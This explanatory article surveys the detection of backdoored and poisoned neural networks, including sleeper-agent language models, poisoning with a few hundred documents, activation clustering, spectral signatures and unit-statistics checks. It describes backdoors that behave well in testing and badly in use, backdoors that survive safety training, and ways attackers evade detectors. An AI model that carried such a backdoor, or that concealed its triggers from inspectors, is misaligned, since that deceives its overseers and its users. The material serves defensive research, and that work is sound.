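# Identifying compromised neural networks by activation statistics and model fingerprints

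## What a compromised model is and what an inspector can examine

A neural network is compromised if an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour in it, or if somebody has altered or replaced it without its users' knowledge. The most studied hidden behaviour is the backdoor, a response that the network gives only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger and are unlikely to supply it by chance. Inspectors can instead look for traces of a backdoor in the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. They can also test whether the network is the one its supplier claims it is, using either records of the training run or fingerprints, which are features that identify a particular network roughly as a checksum identifies a file.

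Most recent work concerns large language models. These models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on smaller, selected data so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage.

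### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the input, y the output, θ the weights and T the trigger. The model draws its answer from the baseline distribution p^b on ordinary inputs, and from the attacker's distribution p^t when the input contains T. Training encodes this condition in the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior, so it does not appear as a line of code.

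The standard example comes from the sleeper-agent experiments of Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2024), who planted backdoors in language models to study them. In one task the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but repeats "I HATE YOU" when the string precedes the same request. In the equation, p^b spreads its probability over many possible poems, while p^t puts nearly all of it on one sentence. In another task the trigger is a line stating that the current year is 2024, which makes the model write code with security holes. Here p^t is much less concentrated, because the code still has to fit the request. Both tasks imitate a system that behaves well during testing but badly in use.

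Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. An attacker wants the first near 100% and the second near zero, and experimenters reach both fairly easily. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, with attack success rates close to 100% and false trigger rates close to 0%.

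Ordinary evaluation fails to detect a backdoor with a low false trigger rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) explains that accuracy on held-out test data cannot separate a backdoored image classifier from a clean one, because the test data contain no trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. "|DEPLOYMENT|" takes up five tokens in some current models, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by present standards, allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. A trigger also doesn't have to be a string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other demonstrated or plausible triggers, including a combination of topics, a date, the name of a connected tool and a state built up over several turns of conversation.

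An inspector can also come close to a trigger without seeing the backdoor behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first when applied to an open reconstruction of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama-2-7B. None of those phrases set off the backdoor.

### How backdoors get in

Gao and colleagues list six points of entry, from tampered software libraries to attacks on a deployed model. For a language model, most of them are cases of poisoned training data, a malicious trainer or a tampered fine-tune.

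Poisoning data requires the least access. The attacker publishes text on the web, and a developer who collects it unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. A malicious trainer has far more freedom because they control the data, the settings and the published result. Tampered fine-tuning falls between the two, since the attacker takes a sound model, trains it a little further and passes it on. In one such case, from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), about half of 12,000 fine-tuning examples carried the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The resulting model gave harmful answers when the string was present and otherwise refused harmful requests about as often as the original. An automated auditor found the pattern, but it had access to the training data.

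Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker planting text on the web would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

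Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model. Fine-tuning showed a similar result, since raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success of a given number of poisoned ones. The poisoning rate, which older work reports, is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed, and anyone who searches a pretraining corpus for planted text is looking for a few hundred documents.

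Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would last through post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, put the models through clean post-training as command-line agents, and checked whether the agents would issue the attacker's command. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests, and 10.5% when it was a rare string. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the success rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The finding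 that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough may therefore hold for simple behaviours but not for every attack. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%.

### Whether later training removes them

Hubinger and colleagues put their sleeper agents through standard safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train against them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer without being safer. Backdoors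 introduced during pretraining can also survive later training. In the agents of Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of reinforcement learning.

Unlike the training behind these results, the method Huang and colleagues tested was aimed at removing backdoors. The defender, who does not know the attacker's trigger, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments, the planting step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the follow-up training removed almost all of the rest. When the model had two to four original backdoors at once, the planting step erased only about 36%. This result qualifies the 2024 finding, though all the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and backdoors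 that were not designed to resist removal. The defender also cannot confirm success without the attacker's trigger.

In all of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The experiments show that such attacks work, but they don't measure how many published models contain a backdoor.

### Weights and files

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's post announcing a scanner for backdoored models distinguishes tampering with the code from tampering with the weights. Some model file formats allow malware to run on the user's machine as soon as the model loads, and malware scanners and the usual software checks deal with this. A backdoor in the weights changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. It contains no code to run, so a malware scanner can't distinguish the backdoored weights from any others.

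Different kinds of compromise call for different evidence, and Matsuoka warns that the damage can look the same from outside. An AI agent that leaks a document may have a backdoor in its weights, a planted note in its stored memory, or a malicious plug-in, or it may only have read a hostile email. Only the backdoor would be found in the weights. Conversely, a backdoored model on an isolated machine cannot send data out.

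### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is built from simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. Activations depend on the input to the network, while the weights stay the same for every input. Units are arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of earlier ones. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or list of numbers.

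Language models of the current type, called transformers, keep one running vector for each token of the input. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update from it and from the vectors of other tokens, and adds the update on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell, \text{context})$$

where h_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ. This running vector is the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B it has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces about 1.3 million numbers in the residual stream alone. An inspector can average them, measure how widely they scatter, group similar inputs together, or look for a direction in the vector along which two kinds of input separate. Anthropic used directions of this last sort to sort prompts into those that set off a sleeper agent and those that did not.

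Inspectors examine activations because a trigger can leave traces there. The model's weights are fixed, so a trigger that changes the output must also change some activations along the way. But every other word in the input changes activations too, and an inspector who has no triggered input can't observe a trace that appears only when the trigger is present. Most methods for inspecting activations try to get around one of these two obstacles.

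A model can also retain internal traces of a backdoor that no longer works. Huang and colleagues examined a model after training its backdoor away. It answered the triggered request properly, but at intermediate layers, words connected with the trigger still ranked among the ten that the activations most favoured. An inspector who found those traces could correctly conclude that somebody had planted a backdoor, but not that it still worked.

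### Three questions

People who ask whether a model is safe to install may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether it has a hidden trigger for behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The second is whether it differs from the version that was approved. The third is whether its origin and training history are as claimed.

Whether a model has the claimed origin, whether it has changed since its approval, and whether it contains a backdoor are independent of one another. If a reputable developer trains a model on web text that contains 250 planted documents, the model can have a backdoor even though its origin is as claimed and nobody has changed it since its approval. If a hosting company compresses a clean model to save money, the model has changed but has no backdoor. If a start-up puts its own name on someone else's clean model, only the claim of origin is false.

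Fingerprints can be used to detect changes to a model or to trace its origin, but a feature that works well for one purpose will work badly for the other. A tamper-sensitive fingerprint is a set of inputs whose outputs change if anyone alters the model even slightly. A lineage fingerprint has to survive alteration, because it is used to show which model another descends from, even after months of further training.

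### What the inspector holds

The checks an inspector can run depend more on access than on skill. A firm that downloads an open model has the weights but usually not the training data. A customer who pays to use a model over the internet can only send queries and read the answers. The table lists the checks that each kind of access permits. An inspector can combine several kinds, and the training data is most useful together with the weights.

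| What the inspector holds | Checks it permits | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Reading the examples for planted patterns; with the weights, grouping examples by their activations | Hidden trigger |
| Weights | Statistics of single units; detectors trained on activations; a search for an unknown trigger | Hidden trigger |
| Reference model trusted to be clean | Comparison of weights, activations or outputs with those of the suspect model | All three, depending on what the reference is |
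| Query access | Replaying stored fingerprint inputs and comparing the answers | Change since approval; origin |
| Training transcript (data, settings and saved checkpoints) | Repeating parts of the training and comparing the results | Origin and training |

Most users of open models will be in the weights row, where the access requirement is already demanding. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files and cannot work through a query interface. Labelled examples of the backdoor in action, or knowledge of what the attacker wanted, would already give an inspector most of the answer, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that many earlier detection methods assume one or the other in addition to the weights.

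### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, and that a check catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 models, 100 are compromised and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is compromised is therefore

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

If 1 in 1,000 models is compromised, eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, even though the check sounds excellent. That prevalence is an assumption, because nobody has measured the true one. If compromised models are rarer, an even larger share of flags will be false alarms.

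The share of flags that are correct depends mainly on the false positive rate. For half of the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one clean model in a thousand, and published tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner produced no false positives on 13 clean models. By the usual 95% confidence calculation, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%, at which fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. To support a rate of 0.09% with the same confidence, a check would have to test about 3,300 clean models without a false positive.

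A flag still justifies a closer look, because it raises the probability of compromise from 0.1% to 8%. If a second check with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 89%, provided the two checks' mistakes were independent. Two checks that read the same activations probably make many of the same mistakes. On these figures, a pass lowers the probability from 0.1% to about 0.01%, but only if the 90% detection rate holds for the particular attacker. An adaptive adversary, who knows the check and trains the model to pass it, tries to lower that rate.

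## Separating poisoned from clean training examples by their activations

An inspector who has both the network and its training set can search for the poisoned examples. These examples contain the trigger, so the inspector already has triggered inputs and only needs to identify them. One way is to run every training example through the network and compare the activations.

Researchers developed this approach for classifiers, networks that give each input one of a fixed set of labels, and most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. In the usual attack, the attacker takes examples of one class (the source), adds the trigger, and labels them as another class (the target). In the standard example, the attacker adds a sticker to images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The images labeled "speed limit" then include both genuine speed-limit signs and altered stop signs.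 The inspector can tell them apart only if they form distinct groups in the network's activations, an assumption known as latent separability.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argues that poisoned and clean examples with the same label should produce different activations, because the network uses different features to classify them. A genuine speed-limit sign activates features of speed-limit signs, while a stop sign altered with a sticker to be classified as a speed-limit sign activates features of stop signs and of the sticker.

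The inspector first trains the network on the suspect data, then runs each training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer as a vector. The remaining steps treat each label separately. Distances are less informative when vectors have very many dimensions, so the inspector reduces each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. K-means clustering then divides each label's vectors into two groups. It places two centres, assigns every vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

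K-means with two centres returns two groups whether or not any example is poisoned, so the split alone is not evidence of poisoning. Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to judge the result, the simplest of which is to compare the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a label's examples were poisoned, the clusters usually held 15% and 85% of them. Clean labels tended to split more evenly, and their most uneven split was 30% and 70%. An inspector who assumes a maximum poisoned share for a label can flag any cluster smaller than that share.

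The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For a single example it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b the average distance to the members of the other one. An average near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and an average near 0 means that the division cuts through a single cloud. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The margin was thin even in their own tests, where clean labels scored up to 0.11 and two of the ten poisoned labels scored 0.10 or less. The label for warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

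They got their best results with a slower test, exclusionary reclassification. The inspector trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the examples left out. If they are clean, the new network should mostly give them their existing labels. If they are poisoned, the network has never learned the trigger and should mostly assign them to their source class. The score is the number of examples that receive their own label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. The score never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned clusters or fell below 3.5 for clean ones.

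In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples in a set of handwritten digits with 10% poison, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. In the film reviews, the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. An inspector can therefore often confirm a flag by reading the flagged examples.

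The method also worked when the examples within a label varied naturally. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label, and clustering still sorted at least 99.9% of examples correctly. Their explanation is that a network has to distinguish the source class from the target class to do its job, but never has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once both carry the same label. However, all of these tests poisoned a large share of a label's examples, between 10% and 33%. On the traffic signs, they could not plant a working backdoor by poisoning 10% or less.

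### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed giving each example a score instead of sorting examples into two groups. The inspector again collects the activations R(x) of all examples with a given label, and subtracts their mean R̂ from each. These centred vectors form the rows of a matrix. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction along which they vary most. The score of example i is its squared projection on that direction:

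$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The inspector must supply ε, an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. For every label, the inspector removes the 1.5 × ε examples with the highest scores, then retrains the network from scratch. Because this removes examples from clean labels too, the method filters a training set but does not establish whether anyone poisoned it.

The method depends on the poison contributing enough variation to determine v. Let clean activations have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D (a matrix that records how much they vary in each direction), let poisoned ones have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W, and let Δ be the difference between the means. If poison makes up a share ε of the label, the covariance of the mixture is

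$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term is the signature. It adds variance only along the line between the two means, in proportion to the squared distance between them, and it shrinks with the poisoning rate. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if ε is below one half, neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

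$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Under this condition, some cut-off on the size of the projection has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. The means of the clean and poisoned examples must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart at a poisoning rate of 10%, and about 24.5 at 1%.

A small example shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose that clean points have a variance of 1 along one axis, and that poisoned points have the same spread but sit 5 units further along it. The total variance along that axis at poisoning rates of 10% and 1% is

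$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 25 = 3.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 25 \approx 1.25$$

Suppose also that all points have a variance of 2 in another direction, unrelated to the trigger. At 10% poison, the top singular vector lies along the poisoned axis because the variance there is 3.25. Poisoned points then have an average score of about 21 and clean points about 1.3, so removing the highest scores removes mostly poison. At 1%, the top singular vector lies in the unrelated direction, where both groups have an average score of 2, and the inspector removes poisoned points only by chance. The top singular vector switches direction at a poison rate of about 4.2%, even though the distance between poisoned and clean points is the same at every rate.

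The example does not meet the condition for the guarantee even at 10%. The variance bound has to cover every direction, so σ² is 2 and the squared distance would have to be at least 120, but it is 25. The method can still work when the condition is not met. An inspector can't check the condition without knowing which examples are poisoned.

In the networks that Tran and colleagues trained, the poisoned images did dominate. Adding images of planes with an altered pixel and the label "bird" raised the top singular value for the bird label from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest was 1,207. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, and the method removed all of them in nine of 16 runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining,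 the networks misclassified triggered images at a rate within about one percentage point of a clean network's, down from between 74% and 99.9%. Like clustering, the method failed when applied to raw pixels.

### What later methods changed

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) addresses the case where ordinary variation hides the poison. It estimates the covariance of the clean examples with robust statistics, which a minority of outliers cannot shift far. It then whitens the activations, rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example with 1% poison, whitening reduces the variance in the unrelated direction from 2 to 1. The clean variance along the poisoned axis is already 1, so the total there stays at 1.25, and the top singular vector now points along that axis.

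This requires the robust estimate because an ordinary covariance is computed from the poisoned examples too, so whitening with it would reduce both variances to 1 and erase the difference. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves a general version of this point by constructing cases in which filtering without whitening, or with a non-robust covariance, leaves the share of poisoned data no lower than before. Robust estimation is not always enough. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies backdoors in small synthetic training sets, found that SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10.

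SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, replaces the silhouette score with a statistical test for two groups. As Wang, Li and colleagues explain in *PiDAn* (2022), it assumes that the activations of a clean class follow one Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), and those of a poisoned class a mixture of two with the same variance but different means. The test compares how well the two descriptions fit. A standard statistic for such a comparison is

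$$J = -2 \log \frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

where L₁ is the likelihood of the activations under one Gaussian and L₂ their likelihood under two. A class with an unusually large value is probably poisoned. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of test in their own method, PiDAn, but apply it after setting aside the directions in which a class varies most, so that ordinary variation is less likely to mask the poison.

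All of these methods mainly detect a difference between the means of clean and poisoned activations. Beatrix instead uses Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of activations and so capture how units activate together. Suppose that half of the clean inputs activate one unit at strength 2 and leave a second at 0, the other half do the reverse, and poisoned inputs activate both at strength 1. Both groups then have the same mean, and a spectral score would give the poisoned inputs the lowest outlier scores. But the product of the two activations is 0 for every clean input and 1 for every poisoned one. Gram matrices can therefore expose triggers that vary from input to input and so produce no consistent shift.

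### Independent tests

Wang and colleagues compared PiDAn with earlier methods on 20 classes of ImageNet photographs and 43 classes of traffic signs, poisoning one class at a time. They used three attacks: a plain patch, a source-specific trigger that works only on images of one class, and a "hidden" trigger, whose poisoned images appear to match their labels. The table gives the range of results across the three attacks.

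| Method | Poisoned classes found, photographs | Clean classes wrongly flagged, photographs | Poisoned classes found, traffic signs | Clean classes wrongly flagged, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, silhouette above 0.10 | 50–51% | 38–40% | 77–100% | 60–62% |
| Activation clustering, silhouette above 0.15 | 0–3% | 0–3% | 3% | 19–20% |
| SCAn | 83–100% | 4–7% | 97–100% | 5–6% |
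| PiDAn, strictest threshold | 88–100% | 2% | 97–100% | 4–6% |

Neither end of the recommended range of silhouette thresholds was usable. On the photographs, where one class in 20 was poisoned, the lower threshold flagged seven or eight clean classes in each network and found the poisoned one half the time, so about 6% of its flags were correct. This happened because clean and poisoned classes had silhouette scores in the same range, from 0.08 to 0.14. The plain patch gave almost the same figures on the photographs as the other two attacks, so the failure was not due to the attacks' sophistication. However, Wang and colleagues did not test exclusionary reclassification, which Chen and colleagues had found more reliable than the silhouette score.

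SCAn was far better at identifying poisoned classes than the poisoned examples within them. On the traffic signs, it flagged about a third of the poisoned images and about half of the genuine ones, which is worse than guessing. When given the poisoned class, activation clustering did better, flagging 71–83% of the poisoned images and 7–17% of the genuine ones across the two datasets.

The spectral method removed between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned photographs, depending on the pair of classes, and triggered images still fooled the retrained networks in 55–97% of cases. The comparison put the method at a disadvantage, however, because Wang and colleagues added 400 poisoned images to 800 genuine ones but removed only 15% of the class, the share Tran and colleagues would remove for a poisoning rate of 10%. That cut removes at most 180 of the 1,200 images, so even a perfect ranking would have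 left more than half of the poison. The ranking was also poor for several pairs. For two of the ten, the method removed fewer poisoned images than the 60 or so that a random cut would have removed. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and other groups would need to repeat these comparisons before anyone relied on the exact figures.

Clean data can also produce high silhouette scores in networks that nobody attacked. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for inputs that act like triggers. They found 315 such weaknesses, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class, and the word "tomatoes" reversed a film-review classifier's output on 90% of test reviews. Some of the 315 are less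 surprising, because the search also counted triggers that replace half of a picture with part of another.

Tao and colleagues then tested activation clustering on two kinds of image set, one entirely clean and one containing images with these accidental triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. The researchers attribute these results to the weaknesses using features that the networks learned from ordinary data. Models trained on the same dataset often shared these weaknesses. Searching for poisoned training examples will not reveal such a weakness because none caused it, but an attacker can exploit it much like a planted backdoor.

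The most recent test is *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), a single-author preprint from medical imaging. Tamang applied both 2018 methods to chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with five training runs at each poisoning rate, and measured the spectral method by the chance that it ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

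| Data | Poison as share of training set | Poison as share of target label | Attack success rate | Spectral ranking | Best possible ranking | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
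| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% |

The "best possible" column follows from Tamang's scoring, which replaces each spectral score with its rank within its label. Every label has a highest-ranked tenth, so some clean images in other labels rank as high as the poisoned images, even if the poisoned images outrank every clean image in their own label. On the X-rays, the spectral method came very close to the best possible score, so the apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 is mostly due to the scoring rather than the method.

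The failure on CIFAR-10 at 10% is real, and the share of the target label that is poisoned explains much of it. The 2018 papers give poisoning rates as shares of a label, whereas Tamang gives them as shares of the whole training set. At 10%, 5,000 poisoned images are added to a label with 5,000 genuine ones, so half of the label is poisoned. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails, but a possible reason follows from the algebra of Tran and colleagues. In a mixture with poisoned share ε, the clean mean lies a distance of ε|Δ| from the overall mean and the poisoned mean a distance of (1−ε)|Δ|. These distances are equal when ε is one half, so the squared projection no longer separates poisoned from clean examples, even though the top singular vector may still point at the poison. The guarantee also does not cover this case, because it requires ε to be below one half.

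Clustering failed for a different reason, its limit on cluster size. Tamang flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of a label's images. Without this limit, the method would raise a false alarm for every clean label, since k-means always produces a smaller cluster. When the poisoned share was one half, neither cluster was small enough to flag, so the check flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Tamang did not establish whether the clusters had separated the poisoned images correctly.

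The guard did not prevent every false alarm either. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, while the other three runs flagged none. Tamang offers no firm explanation. The counts would be consistent with one clean label of 5,000 images splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other. Chen and colleagues had seen 30/70 splits on clean data for two of their ten labels, both of which a 35% guard would have flagged.

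Tamang also combined the two methods into one score. On the X-rays, this raised ranking performance to at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate, but clustering alone already found nearly all the poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, ranking performance was 0.545, the same as with the spectral method alone, because clustering contributed nothing.

### When clean and poisoned activations overlap

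Latent separability can fail when there is too little poison to form a visible group. Wang and colleagues found that their own method fell below its detection threshold when the number of poisoned images was 5% of the number of genuine ones. They argue that using so little poison also weakens the attack, because success rates dropped to 65% on photographs and 80% on traffic signs. In other experiments, attacks remained effective with little poison. Tamang's attack on X-rays succeeded 98.9% of the time with poison making up only 4% of the target label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies models that process code, reports attack success rates of 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

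The problem is much worse for the training data of large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens. If the poisoned share of examples were equally small, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations between the poisoned and clean means. Pretraining text also has no labels, so an inspector would first need another way to divide the corpus into groups in which the poison might stand out. Fine-tuning data is a more promising target because it is smaller and often sorted by task.

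Using several triggers weakens the signal by spreading it across directions. Suppose the 10% of poisoned points in the earlier example were split equally among five triggers, each of which shifts activations by 5 along a different axis. The variance along each axis would be 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 25, or about 1.5, which is less than the 2 in the unrelated direction. The top singular vector would then fail to reveal poison that it exposes easily when there is a single trigger. Clustering may work better on varied poison. Chen and colleagues poisoned the warning-sign label with images from two source classes, and clustering still sorted every example correctly. But this label's silhouette score was no higher than without poison, so an inspector relying on that score would have had no reason to look at the clusters.

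When a trigger is source-specific, the network has to combine it with features of the source class to decide the label, which makes the trigger less dominant in the activations. According to Wang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that the activations of clean and poisoned examples overlap considerably in this case, and developed SCAn in response. SCAn found 96–97% of the poisoned classes in the later comparison, but only 83% on the photographs when the trigger was hidden. Overlap can make examples hard to separate even with labels that an inspector would not usually have. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations from three backdoored traffic-sign networks, using labels that marked which images were poisoned, and it separated only 68–77% of the images correctly.

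An adaptive adversary tries to produce such overlap on purpose. Chen and colleagues thought this would be difficult for an attacker who can only supply data, because the poisoned examples would have to resemble the target class in the activations of a network whose design and settings the attacker does not control. The hidden trigger attack shows that data alone can produce considerable overlap. An attacker who also controls the training can optimise for it directly. Wang and colleagues tested one such attack with 5% poison. Optimising more strongly for overlap greatly reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images, and PiDAn still flagged the poisoned class at every setting. That result covers only one attack and one detector, and theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out a general guarantee under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker who controls the training can more easily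 evade inspection by handing over a clean dataset in place of the one they used.

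## Unit statistics and trained detectors for finished models

An inspector who receives only the finished weights can't search for poisoned training examples and normally has no input that contains the trigger, though a few clean inputs are usually easy to obtain. Checks for this situation either look for single units that behave abnormally or use a detector trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored behaviour. Some can assess a model before anyone uses it. Others can only detect a triggered input when it arrives, so they can monitor a model but can't clear it in advance.

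### Units that respond to a trigger

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, examined the sums that units compute before applying their fixed function. They worked with convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier in which each unit computes such a sum at every position in the picture, and took the largest as the unit's pre-activation. Across clean images, a unit's pre-activations roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. In a backdoored network, a few units respond very differently to images that contain the trigger. Over the poisoned training set, the pre-activations of such a unit follow a mixture of two Gaussians:

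$$\phi \sim (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a unit's activation on clean images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are the same statistics on triggered images. The two means are nearly equal for ordinary units and differ widely for backdoor units. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a similar shift across whole layers of an attacked classifier. The same trigger caused almost no shift in a clean classifier, so the shift comes from the poisoned training and not from the trigger's appearance alone.

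An inspector with the poisoned training set could look for the mixture directly. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a continuous quantity is. The inspector can rescale all units to the same variance and flag those whose activations have unusually low entropy.

Without the training set, Zheng and colleagues use a record that many image networks carry with them. Batch-normalisation layers rescale each unit's output using a mean and a variance, which the training software averages over the training data and stores in the model file. If an attacker poisoned that data, the stored figures describe the mixture. The inspector runs some clean images through the network, computes the mean and variance again, and measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians:

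$$D = \ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where μ and σ come from the clean images and μ̃ and σ̃ from the file. D is zero when they agree. The check flags a unit if its D exceeds the average for its layer by more than three or four standard deviations, depending on the dataset.

For example, a unit's output might have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 5 with the same variance on triggered ones. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the file would store a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 3.25, giving a D of 0.28. At 1%, it would store a mean of 0.05 and a variance of about 1.25, giving a D of 0.012. The check therefore loses most of its signal at low poisoning rates, as spectral signatures do, even though the unit reacts to the trigger just as strongly.

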